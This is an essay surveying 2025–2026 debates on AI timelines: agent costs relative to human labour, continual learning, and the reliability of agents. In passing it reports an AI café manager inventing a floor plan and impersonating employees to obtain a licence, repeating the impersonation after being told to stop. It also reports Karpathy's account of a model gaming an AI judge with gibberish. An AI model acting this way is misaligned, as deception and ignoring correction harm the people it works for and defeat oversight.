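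Suppose one agent does a one-hour task for $1, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $8. Spending per task has risen eightfold, but so has the cost of hiring a person, from $120 to $960 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. The agent still costs less than 1% as much as the person, and developers could repeat the improvement many times without making AI less competitive. Now suppose the successor does the same one-hour task more reliably, but needs $8 to do it. It now costs about 7% as much as a person, and two more eightfold increases would take that above 400%. Greenblatt thinks only this second case should be called inference scaling, because only this kind of improvement has to stop when AI becomes as expensive as people.

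Greenblatt expected that an agent's costs would at first grow in line with task length, as a person's do, and that returns would level off at some point. A better model would cost a little less at every length and go further before levelling off. He illustrated this with made-up data, so he was offering a hypothesis about METR's results, not testing it. He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 fitted this pattern. One likely exception was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances were probably ways to use far more computation relative to human cost.

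Ord replied that he thought Greenblatt's idea had merit but hadn't quite found the dividing line. At low budgets, METR's curves were even steeper than Greenblatt had supposed. Some horizons grew as roughly the fifth power of spending, so doubling the budget made the horizon about 32 times longer. But newer models didn't beat older ones at every budget. With few tokens, o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5. Ord also noticed that the sweet spot could get more expensive per hour even when a new model was better at every price, and he wasn't sure how to interpret this.

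Greenblatt answered that METR's curves don't show the best an agent can do for a given amount of money. METR had run each agent with one large budget, and the curves show how much it had finished at each level of spending. An agent that knows it has $100 may leave an essential step until it has spent $90, as GPT-5 tended to do, so it looks useless at $50. With a $50 budget from the start, it might have finished. Ord accepted this. It weakens his evidence a good deal, because he had used the shape of these curves to locate both the sweet spots and the saturation points.

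### What successful attempts cost

A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested settling the question by comparing how fast costs and time horizons double. In an analysis for Redwood, Anders Cairns Woodruff made a more thorough version of this comparison using METR's public data on individual attempts. Woodruff estimated the cost of each attempt from its token count and the model's listed price, then divided it by the human cost of the same task in METR's data.

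For each model, Woodruff took the successful attempts on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon. The median cost ratio for the best current models was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. This is close to the 30-fold advantage Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in April 2025.

A low median is compatible with some very expensive successes on the longest tasks, which matter most for raising a horizon. But Woodruff found that cost ratios fell as tasks got longer, so expensive successes don't explain the trend. This doesn't mean agents are more efficient at long tasks, since they complete few of them, and probably the ones that happen to be cheap.

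Woodruff then asked what would happen if companies refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. Let p(t) be the chance that a model completes a task of length t, and a(t) the chance that a success costs less than the cap. The affordable horizon is the longest t for which

p(t) × a(t) ≥ 0.5

For models released since 2024, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at 1/4 of human cost, capped at 1/32, or uncapped. If human work costs $120 an hour, the 1/32 cap allows $3.75 for each hour of that work. Requiring an 80% chance of success instead of 50% gave doubling times of 2.8 to 3.1 months. The tightest caps excluded some models, but enough recent ones met them for the trend to continue.

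Woodruff's cost figures are far lower than Ord's, even for the same model. GPT-5 completed tasks that take humans one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, or less than a dollar per hour of human work. On the chart Ord used, GPT-5 needed a spending limit of at least $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours.

Both figures are correct, but Ord's limit can reflect the price of tasks much longer than the horizon. A time horizon is the midpoint of a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so a success on an eight-hour task raises it. Suppose GPT-5 can do some eight-hour tasks for $10 each. With a limit of $3, all of those become failures and the horizon shortens, even though GPT-5 still does the one-hour tasks just as well for the same $1.29. The limit has to rise to $10 to restore the original horizon. Ord's method then divides the price of a long task by the length of a much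 shorter one. With a horizon of 1.6 hours, that gives about $6 an hour, roughly seven times what GPT-5 actually cost on tasks of about that length.

Woodruff found that the method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. This variation matters more to Ord's argument than the size of the error. Correcting an error that was the same for every model would have lowered the costs without changing the trend, but an error that varies sevenfold across models could easily produce a trend by itself. Ord's trend also depended heavily on o3 and GPT-5, whose prices METR had only estimated.

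Woodruff's method has several weaknesses. It counts only successes, but a company that uses agents also pays for their failures. When Woodruff included failures, costs rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were expensive, but there was still no upward trend. METR's data gives only the total number of tokens, so Woodruff had to assume that agents read about as many as they wrote. The models also ran in different software, which METR warns makes their costs hard to compare. They may have trained on similar tasks, which would make them unusually cheap on these. On the other hand, nobody had tried to minimize costs, so careful users could probably pay less.

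These problems affect the 3% figure more than they affect the lack of a trend. Even if failures are as common and as expensive as successes, that only doubles the ratio to 6%. Ord commented on a draft of Woodruff's analysis. He also told a reader of his own essay that a subset of METR's data was enough to raise the question but not really to answer it. Wiblin later retracted what he had told listeners about this.

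Longer tasks have since given similar results. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a test in which an agent must recreate an entire program without seeing its code. According to Clark (2026), who writes the newsletter Import AI, Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of these tasks in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $120 an hour and 40 hours a week, that would cost $9,600 to $81,600, so the model cost 0.3% to 2.6% as much as a person. Epoch AI reports that one of the largest tasks cost $2,600. Many other coding tests allow only $1 to $10, even for work that would take a person weeks, so they may underestimate what a model could do with a larger budget that is still small compared with a salary.

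### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Even if the newest models did cost more than people, they wouldn't stay more expensive for long. Epoch AI pointed out in its reply to Ord that every model in his cost analysis had been among the best available when it came out. Once one model can do a task, other models can soon do it for less, because developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips improve.

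In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could get the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given result generally falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a result that costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

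Gundlach and colleagues found a similar range. The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on the mock AIME. They estimated a 4.7-fold annual fall for SWE-bench, but had so little data that prices might not have fallen at all. They attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper chips and competition between companies.

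Ord had forecast how fast prices would fall. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that most people find easy and that earlier language models couldn't do. A preview of o3 scored 88% on it in December 2024. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord calculated that this cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for $3. He expected better algorithms to cut costs by a factor of 3 each year and cheaper chips by a further factor of 1.4. Together they would cut costs about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take five years. He wrote that OpenAI had given people a glimpse of what should be possible at the same cost in 2030.

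A year later, ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, and put the cost of the o3 result at about $4,500 a puzzle. The price had fallen about 390-fold, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. At Ord's rate, that fall would have taken more than four years. The price was still about four times what he had assumed a person would cost, but most of the gap between them had closed in a fifth of the time he had allowed.

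ARC-AGI-1 is probably an extreme case, because it was a famous target and the o3 preview used a very large amount of computation. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks make prices seem to fall faster than they do, because small models that imitate larger ones do especially well on tests but are more brittle elsewhere. There may be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent. But even a much slower fall in prices would shorten the delay that Ord was worried about. If the first AI that can do a job costs k times as much as a person, and the price falls by a factor of f each year, AI will cost the same as a person after log k / log f years.

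| Starting cost compared with a person | Price falls 4-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 17 months | 1 year |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 5 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |

Ord's figure for o3, about three times the cost of a person, would therefore mean a delay of less than a year. The delay would keep growing, as he expected, only if the starting cost kept rising relative to human wages. If every year that cost doubled while prices fell fivefold, each year's new abilities would take about five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Woodruff's data show no such rise, and at a cost ratio of 3% there is no delay.

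### Where cost still matters

Record results on some tests are getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench and the mock AIME had risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This is compatible with falling prices. If the price of a given result falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes 100 times more computation, the record costs ten times more than before. Larger tasks don't explain the increase, because the questions on these tests don't get longer from year to year. Greenblatt agreed that this kind of inference scaling couldn't go on forever. So Ord was right that some of the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from spending more on the same work, but his extension of the argument to METR's time horizons failed.

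Cheap agents also don't make it affordable to attempt tasks far beyond their time horizon. A commenter on Ord's essay combined the cost figures with his earlier half-life model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the horizon. If every attempt costs a fraction r of the human price, the average cost of a success, again as a fraction of the human price, is

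r × 2^(t/h)

If r is 3%, the agent costs more than a person on tasks longer than about five horizons. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises that limit to only about eight horizons, while making its horizon ten times as long raises the limit tenfold. Ord agreed that falling prices can't substitute for better models here. He also thought Gus Hamilton, who had reanalysed METR's data, was probably right that success falls off more slowly on long tasks than the half-life model implies. The limit at 3% would be around 15 horizons with Hamilton's fitted curve, but a person may then have to check many failed attempts to find one that worked.

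Checking may cost more than the AI does, even on shorter tasks. A computer scores METR's tasks, so nobody has to pay to find out which attempts succeeded. Suppose a person needs a tenth of the task's usual time to check each attempt, and half of the attempts fail. For each success, the AI then costs 6% of the price of having a human do the task, and the checking costs 20%. Another commenter, replying to Greenblatt, argued that the AI itself would also cost more, relative to a human, in ordinary jobs. An engineer who spends four hours on a task uses much of that time to work out what the task is, helped by knowledge of the code, the users and the company. An agent without that knowledge may explore many wrong approaches, each of which adds to the cost.

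The total cost of inference had become large at OpenAI by September 2026, when its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. By comparison, eight hours of human work at Ord's rate cost $960. These figures don't give the ratio of agent to human costs for the same work, because agents may do many days' worth of work in a day. Human labor also still added to the cost, because over the previous six months a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours.

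Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. At that rate, spending would grow 4,096-fold in a year, whereas the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Growth in use will therefore have to slow sharply, however little each task costs. This limits how quickly AI can take over work across the economy, but has less effect on when AI first becomes able to do that work, which is what most timelines forecast.

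METR has since begun to measure cost more directly. In a July note, METR (2026) acknowledges that the level at which a model's score plateaus has no clear meaning if the score keeps rising with spending. The price of reaching a fixed score is also no use for a model that can't reach it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes an alternative called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person produce the same improvement. The AI is the better choice only below that budget. On the chart Ord used in 2025, GPT-5's expenditure horizon would have been about $240, where its curve met the line for people at two hours, although the estimated prices and early cut-offs probably made that figure too low.

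In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord didn't expect cost to have a big effect straight away and predicted only a slight slowdown in 2026. He said METR's horizons might keep rising partly because companies were spending more on inference, a cost the test ignores. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027. If rising costs are going to cause it, cost ratios should start to climb first.

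## Dwarkesh Patel's argument that models cannot learn on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on June 2, 2025, Patel (2025) argued that models lacked continual learning, an ability most jobs depend on. Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training has ended, as a new employee does.

Patel isn't an AI researcher, and he argued largely from his own attempts to use the models. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast that would tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post or help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten, and the experience lengthened his timeline.

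### What a new employee picks up

Patel thought people were useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. His human editors had become very good by noticing what his audience liked and what excited him. METR's staff worked much faster than its outside contractors, which gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge can matter, although differences in skill probably explain part of the gap.

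A language model doesn't accumulate knowledge this way, because its parameters stay the same after training. Whatever it works out during a session exists only in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote them and showed it the result, its suggestions started to improve, but the improvement was gone by the next session.

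Patel compared trying to teach a model on the job to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, and at the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Patel saw no easy solution. Claude Code could summarize a long session and continue from the summary, but it would then often undo hard-won improvements because the summary left out the reasons for them. Developers could train a model further with RL, but someone would have to build a practice environment for each small part of the job, which nobody had needed to do for his editors. A smarter model might design its own exercises from a user's comments, but that sounded really hard to him, and he didn't know how well it would work across different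 kinds of task.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

### Even odds for 2028 and 2032

Patel said he would take a 50/50 bet on 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on various websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He gave 2032, at the same odds, for an AI that could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

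Bricken and Sholto Douglas, both at Anthropic, had forecast AI that could do taxes by the end of 2026, earlier than Patel expected. Patel doubted their forecast because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because the internet has no record of people using computers as large as its record of their writing. He also argued that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. OpenAI needed about two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, although the idea behind o1, training a model on problems with checkable answers, seems obvious in hindsight.

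Patel had less evidence for his 2032 forecast. He knew of no obvious way to add continual learning to a language model, but he considered seven years a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

Both dates are midpoints of very wide distributions. Patel thought a dangerous superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough to justify preparing for it. He also thought the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply after 2030, because the computation used to train the best models had been growing more than fourfold a year and couldn't keep growing at that rate. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, he thought the world might stay fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

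Patel thought solving continual learning would have enormous effects. Copies of one model could work throughout the economy, each learning its own job, and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The model would in effect be learning every job in the world, and might become superintelligent quite quickly without any better algorithms. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He expected some warning, since companies compete to release new features and would probably release a crude version of continual learning first.

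### More impressive than useful

Six months later, Patel (2025) used the AI companies' own spending as evidence in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The companies were paying an industry of suppliers to build practice environments for skills such as browsing the web or making financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this was a waste of money if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI wasn't close if they wouldn't.

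This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company that expects to have AGI in three years still needs customers until then, and teaching a model Excel once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted the point about efficiency for common tools, but replied that most jobs also need a lot of company-specific knowledge. He gave an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem that they could easily train a model to solve. But each lab prepares its slides in its own way, and the biologist would have another small task the next day. Building a training pipeline for each task would cost more than it saved.

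Patel also rejected the common explanation that businesses are just slow to adopt new technology. Companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell in advance who will be good. An AI with human abilities would be much easier to hire, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel thought businesses would spend trillions of dollars a year on such AIs. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions a year, and he estimated AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of that.

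Patel wrote that models were getting "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", but more useful only at the rate that people with long timelines predict. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that knowledge work required more than he had realised. He now expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to fully automate 95% of knowledge jobs, within "the next decade or two". He thought companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

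### Sutton and Sutskever

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques of RL, was one of two guests that autumn who went further than Patel. In Patel's September interview, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. He didn't think developers could make up for this by teaching a model everything in advance, because each worker deals with particular clients and colleagues who have their own preferences, and the world is too big for anyone to anticipate them all. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get stuck with it. He gave no date for AGI.

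In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, from November, Ilya Sutskever expected an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. He thought the deeper problem was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. He imagined superintelligence starting out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

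Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", but thought the companies using them might still earn "stupendous revenue". So although Patel had used low revenue as evidence for his own view, high revenue alone wouldn't prove Sutskever wrong.

### Notes, long contexts and retraining

The most detailed reply to the June essay was *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody had solved continual learning but thought that users could often work around the problem. If a model needs four corrected paragraphs to pick up Patel's style, Patel can save good examples and put them into the context at the start of every session. If Claude Code keeps removing an improvement, a user can add a comment to the code explaining why it is there, as human programmers do for each other.

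A model also has advantages over the saxophone students. Its context window can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, it can look up further notes, and the teacher can restart it from the same state as often as they like. It can also write software. Mowshowitz was confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

In a July interview, TBPN's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), Patel answered that longer contexts wouldn't be enough. A language model relates every token in its context to the others, so the computation this takes grows with the square of the context's length. Going from 2 million tokens to a billion makes the context 500 times longer and this part of the computation 250,000 times larger. A model therefore can't reread years of work for every answer, but it could still keep good notes and search them. Notes work well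 for facts, such as why a line of code has to stay, but less well for taste, which is what Patel wanted from his editors.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that training people is expensive. Some employees take years to earn back their cost, and an American doctor needs four years of medical school and four of residency after college. Hardly anyone had put comparable effort into fitting a model to one job, because a better model would be out in a few months. If progress stalled, that effort would become worthwhile. He was inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's both for AI doing taxes and for AI learning on the job.

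Developers could also retrain the model itself. In a comment on Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that the fictional company in *AI 2027* does this every week, then every day, with more and more data from real jobs. The company uses a clumsy method in early 2027 and a better one by the middle of the year. Kokotajlo put the chance of continual learning by the end of 2028 at 50%, because he expected AI to have taken over AI research by then and to solve such problems much faster than people would. Patel replied in December that people had been looking for the algorithm for AGI for most of a century, and that he found it very implausible that a machine without a child's ability to learn would find it.

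Ryan Greenblatt, who also commented on the June essay, thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. People at work notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what RL does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thought both were improving. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, while companies would soon use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best people would therefore far surpass them almost immediately. He guessed that companies would fully automate AI research before reaching that efficiency, by using more data and computation to make up for inefficient learning.

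Research in 2026 made some progress on parts of this problem. Hübotter and colleagues used self-distillation to train a model on feedback about its own failures, which is close to what Patel said users couldn't do. But their feedback came from running programs, while an editor's job takes months and produces no error messages. Frequent retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned earlier.

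Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. The company's research goal is a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. Sutton still objected to the models that businesses were using in 2026 because "the weights", or parameters, "never change".

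### What AI earned in 2026

Patel's remark about usefulness went out of date within months. According to Wiblin, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of 700% in the six months to July 2026, which would multiply it by eight in a year. METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months, which is also a factor of eight per year. Revenue and task length are different kinds of quantity, but by these measures models were becoming useful about as fast as they were becoming impressive.

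Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from a single month, reached $47 billion in May. Its gross margin on running the models rose from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it wasn't making these sales at a loss. Demand for chips has also been strong. Computing power normally gets about 30% cheaper each year, but the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half after December 2025.

In December 2025, Patel forecast that AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. By July 2026, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for annualized revenue of over $200 billion by the end of that year, though he saw no such progress. If he was right, the revenue would arrive about four years earlier than Patel forecast.

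Comparing revenue with wages was also a poor test of how close AI was to AGI. Suppose knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year. If AI did all of their work at 3% of the human price, roughly what Redwood Research found for METR's software tasks, it would bring in only $900 billion. Competition pushes prices down, as Sutskever had told Patel, so companies could automate a large share of work without earning trillions from it.

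But Patel had made an exception for coding, and coding agents had impressed people most. A better test of his argument is whether AI can do other kinds of work, especially whole jobs.

### Set tasks and whole businesses

GDPval is OpenAI's collection of predefined computer tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years of experience. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat the human experts about 40% of the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human's work to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. People did the original grading and AI did the later grading, so the exact figure may overstate the models' performance. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had also preferred the human work, so the improvement is probably real.

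These are single tasks with clear instructions. Wiblin also looked at several trials in which an AI has to decide for itself what needs doing:

| Trial | The AI's job | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier |
| AI Village | Carry out real projects, such as fundraising and events | $2,000 raised for charity, 23 people at an event in a park |
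| Andon Labs café, Stockholm | Manage a real café with two baristas | $10,378 in sales, bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Andon Labs shop, San Francisco | Manage a real shop | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |
| AA-Briefcase | Do a month's office work from thousands of disorganised files | Best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks |

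Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player could make over $60,000. If the models' results kept growing tenfold a year, they would reach that in about nine months. But the best strategy is odd because it involves bargaining suppliers' prices down to almost nothing, and some newer models did worse because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically.

The café did open and serve coffee. Its AI manager, Mona, hired the baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. Mona also made up the floor plan in that application, ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the day's food. If no other money came in, the café spent about $2.50 for every dollar of sales. The shop's losses came mostly from San Francisco rents. Most new cafés run by people fail too, and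 neither trial had a human manager for comparison, so we can't judge from the losses how far the AI was behind one.

Wiblin concluded that AI was much worse at messy work than at well-defined tasks. He thought it had gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". Nobody had a way to measure whether the gap was closing.

Missing memory explains only some of these failures. Mona once impersonated an employee of Andon Labs to get an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name, which a person who learned from correction wouldn't do. But the shop's AI gave hardly any thought to long-term strategy, the models in the AI Village planned too much and did too little, and those in the vending simulation never considered how to maximise profit. These failures look more like bad judgement. Greenblatt had made a similar point about programming in 2025, saying that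 agents usually failed because they were confused or bad at working alone, not because they couldn't learn on the job.

### Agents that worked without continual learning

Agents became useful even though models still had the obstacle Patel described, that they could not learn on the job. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and over December tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to do large pieces of work on its own. Wiblin knew of no better explanation than more data, computation and RL. As the models improved, they made fewer mistakes at each step, until programmers could save time by handing over well-specified tasks.

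A small improvement at each step can have this effect because errors compound. A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time completes the whole task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. Users would call the first model unreliable and the second useful, even though neither has learned anything on the job.

Patel had allowed for this in June 2025, when he wrote that written summaries would fail mostly outside software engineering, which is already very text-based. A program's code, tests and comments record much of what a newcomer needs to know, and an agent can read them again every time it starts. He was wrong to treat continual learning as necessary for AI to be worth a lot of money. The trials of whole businesses are more favourable to his narrower claim that AI can't replace an employee without continual learning.

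Even Patel's own production work had changed by September 2026. In a sponsor's message on the page for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he describes using an AI agent as a producer. When his editor posts a rough cut of an interview, the agent matches Patel's notes to the exact moments they refer to. The message is an advertisement, and the task is only part of a job, but he had struggled to get this kind of help a year earlier.

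How much continual learning matters for timelines depends on whether AI needs it to do AI research. Much of that research is software, where agents were improving fastest. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts that by the end of the year AI could do some software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. If such skills are enough to automate AI research, a lack of continual learning would hold back AI in other jobs without delaying AGI much, because automated researchers could work on the missing ability. Patel's 2032 is still a reasonable date if research also takes the judgement people build up over years on a project.

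Patel no longer seems to believe this argument himself. On November 24, 2026, he defended his new forecast of superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He still held that models were less productive because of the learning abilities they lacked, and he thought it naive to look at GPT-6 and expect it to automate all white-collar work. But he now based his forecast on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is much closer to the route Kokotajlo had proposed in the comments on Patel's first essay.

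## Andrej Karpathy's forecast of a decade for working agents

Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others had called 2025 the year of agents. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published on October 17, Karpathy said this would instead be the decade of agents, because they would take about that long to get working.

Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. He asked Patel when he would rather give his employees' work to Claude or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpathy used both every day and found them extremely impressive, so when he said that agents "just don't work", he meant that nobody could use one in place of an employee. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. In a blog post about the interview, he agreed that agents able to replace a person wouldn't arrive that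 year, but said good coding agents already existed.

Karpathy kept OpenAI's original definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, but reluctantly excluded physical work. An intern who could learn any desk job would nearly meet this definition, which is why the interview's title could present the two forecasts as one.

### What the intern was missing

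Karpathy said models weren't intelligent enough, weren't good enough with images and other material besides text, couldn't operate a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them.

Years earlier at OpenAI, Karpathy had tried to build an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because random clicking almost never earns a reward. It needed the knowledge that a language model gets from pre-training, which wasn't available yet. Karpathy thought researchers had tried to build complete agents too early several times, and might be doing so again. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He wrote that once the groundwork exists, new abilities tend to arrive quickly and without much extra work.

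Karpathy agreed with Patel's argument about continual learning. He compared what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of a book read a year ago, and its context window to working memory. He thought that people turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and that models do nothing similar. A model could be trained on its own reflections about what happened, but those reflections are too alike. Karpathy said ChatGPT has about three jokes, and that if you ask a model ten times to think about a chapter of a book, each answer looks fine but all ten are the same. A model that keeps training on such material gets worse.

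Karpathy complained that reinforcement learning judges a whole attempt by one final result. If three attempts out of a hundred solve a maths problem, training makes every token of those three more likely, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would instead review the solution and work out which parts had gone well.

Grading each step is the obvious remedy, but it requires deciding how much credit a partial solution deserves. If another AI does the grading, the model being trained learns to produce bad solutions that still score well. Karpathy described a case where the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the AI judge had never encountered before and gave full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject such text, but it will still score other bad solutions highly. He thought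 AI judges might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

Karpathy still considered RL an advance, saying that everything before it was much worse. In a review of the year that Willison (2025) quoted in December, he described RL on checkable tasks as the major new stage of training. He expected models to need three to five more big changes to their algorithms, but didn't say how long each would take.

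### Code that nobody had written before

Karpathy's most concrete evidence was nanochat, a project he had just finished. Its code, about 8,000 lines, covers every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. It took him a bit over a month, and he wrote most of it himself with autocomplete because he found coding agents "net unhelpful".

The agents kept treating Karpathy's code as ordinary code. Nanochat trains a model on eight chips at once, and the chips have to combine their results at every step. Programmers normally use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own shorter routine, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added error handling he didn't want and used outdated functions.

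Coding agents were more helpful to Karpathy where he knew less or cared less. He let them write part of a routine report, and they helped him translate the program that splits text into tokens into Rust, a language he was fairly new to. He had a working version in another language and tests to check the result against. In METR's trial that year, AI similarly slowed programmers most on the kinds of job they knew best.

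Patel connected this to timelines, because the fastest forecasts have AI taking over AI research and Karpathy had found it worst at writing AI research code. Karpathy agreed and said this was why his timelines were a bit longer. Mowshowitz also accepted it as evidence for longer timelines, but presumed that Karpathy had unusually high standards and worked on problems that were unusually hard for AI. This evidence also comes from one person's experience with the models available in one autumn, so a better model could quickly make it outdated.

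### The march of nines

Karpathy said many of his intuitions came from leading Tesla's self-driving work between 2017 and 2022. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014 he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car and thought the technology was very close. In 2025 he still didn't consider it finished, because there were few of the cars, they weren't economical, and people in remote centres helped them when they had trouble.

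Karpathy explained his forecast by what he called a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each nine takes the same amount of work. Tesla got through two or three of them in his five years there.

Each extra nine of reliability matters a lot for an agent because its errors compound. An agent that gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time at p = 0.99, but only about once in 38,000 attempts at the demonstration's 90%. The task length it completes half the time is about 7 steps at 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, or roughly ten times longer with each added nine.

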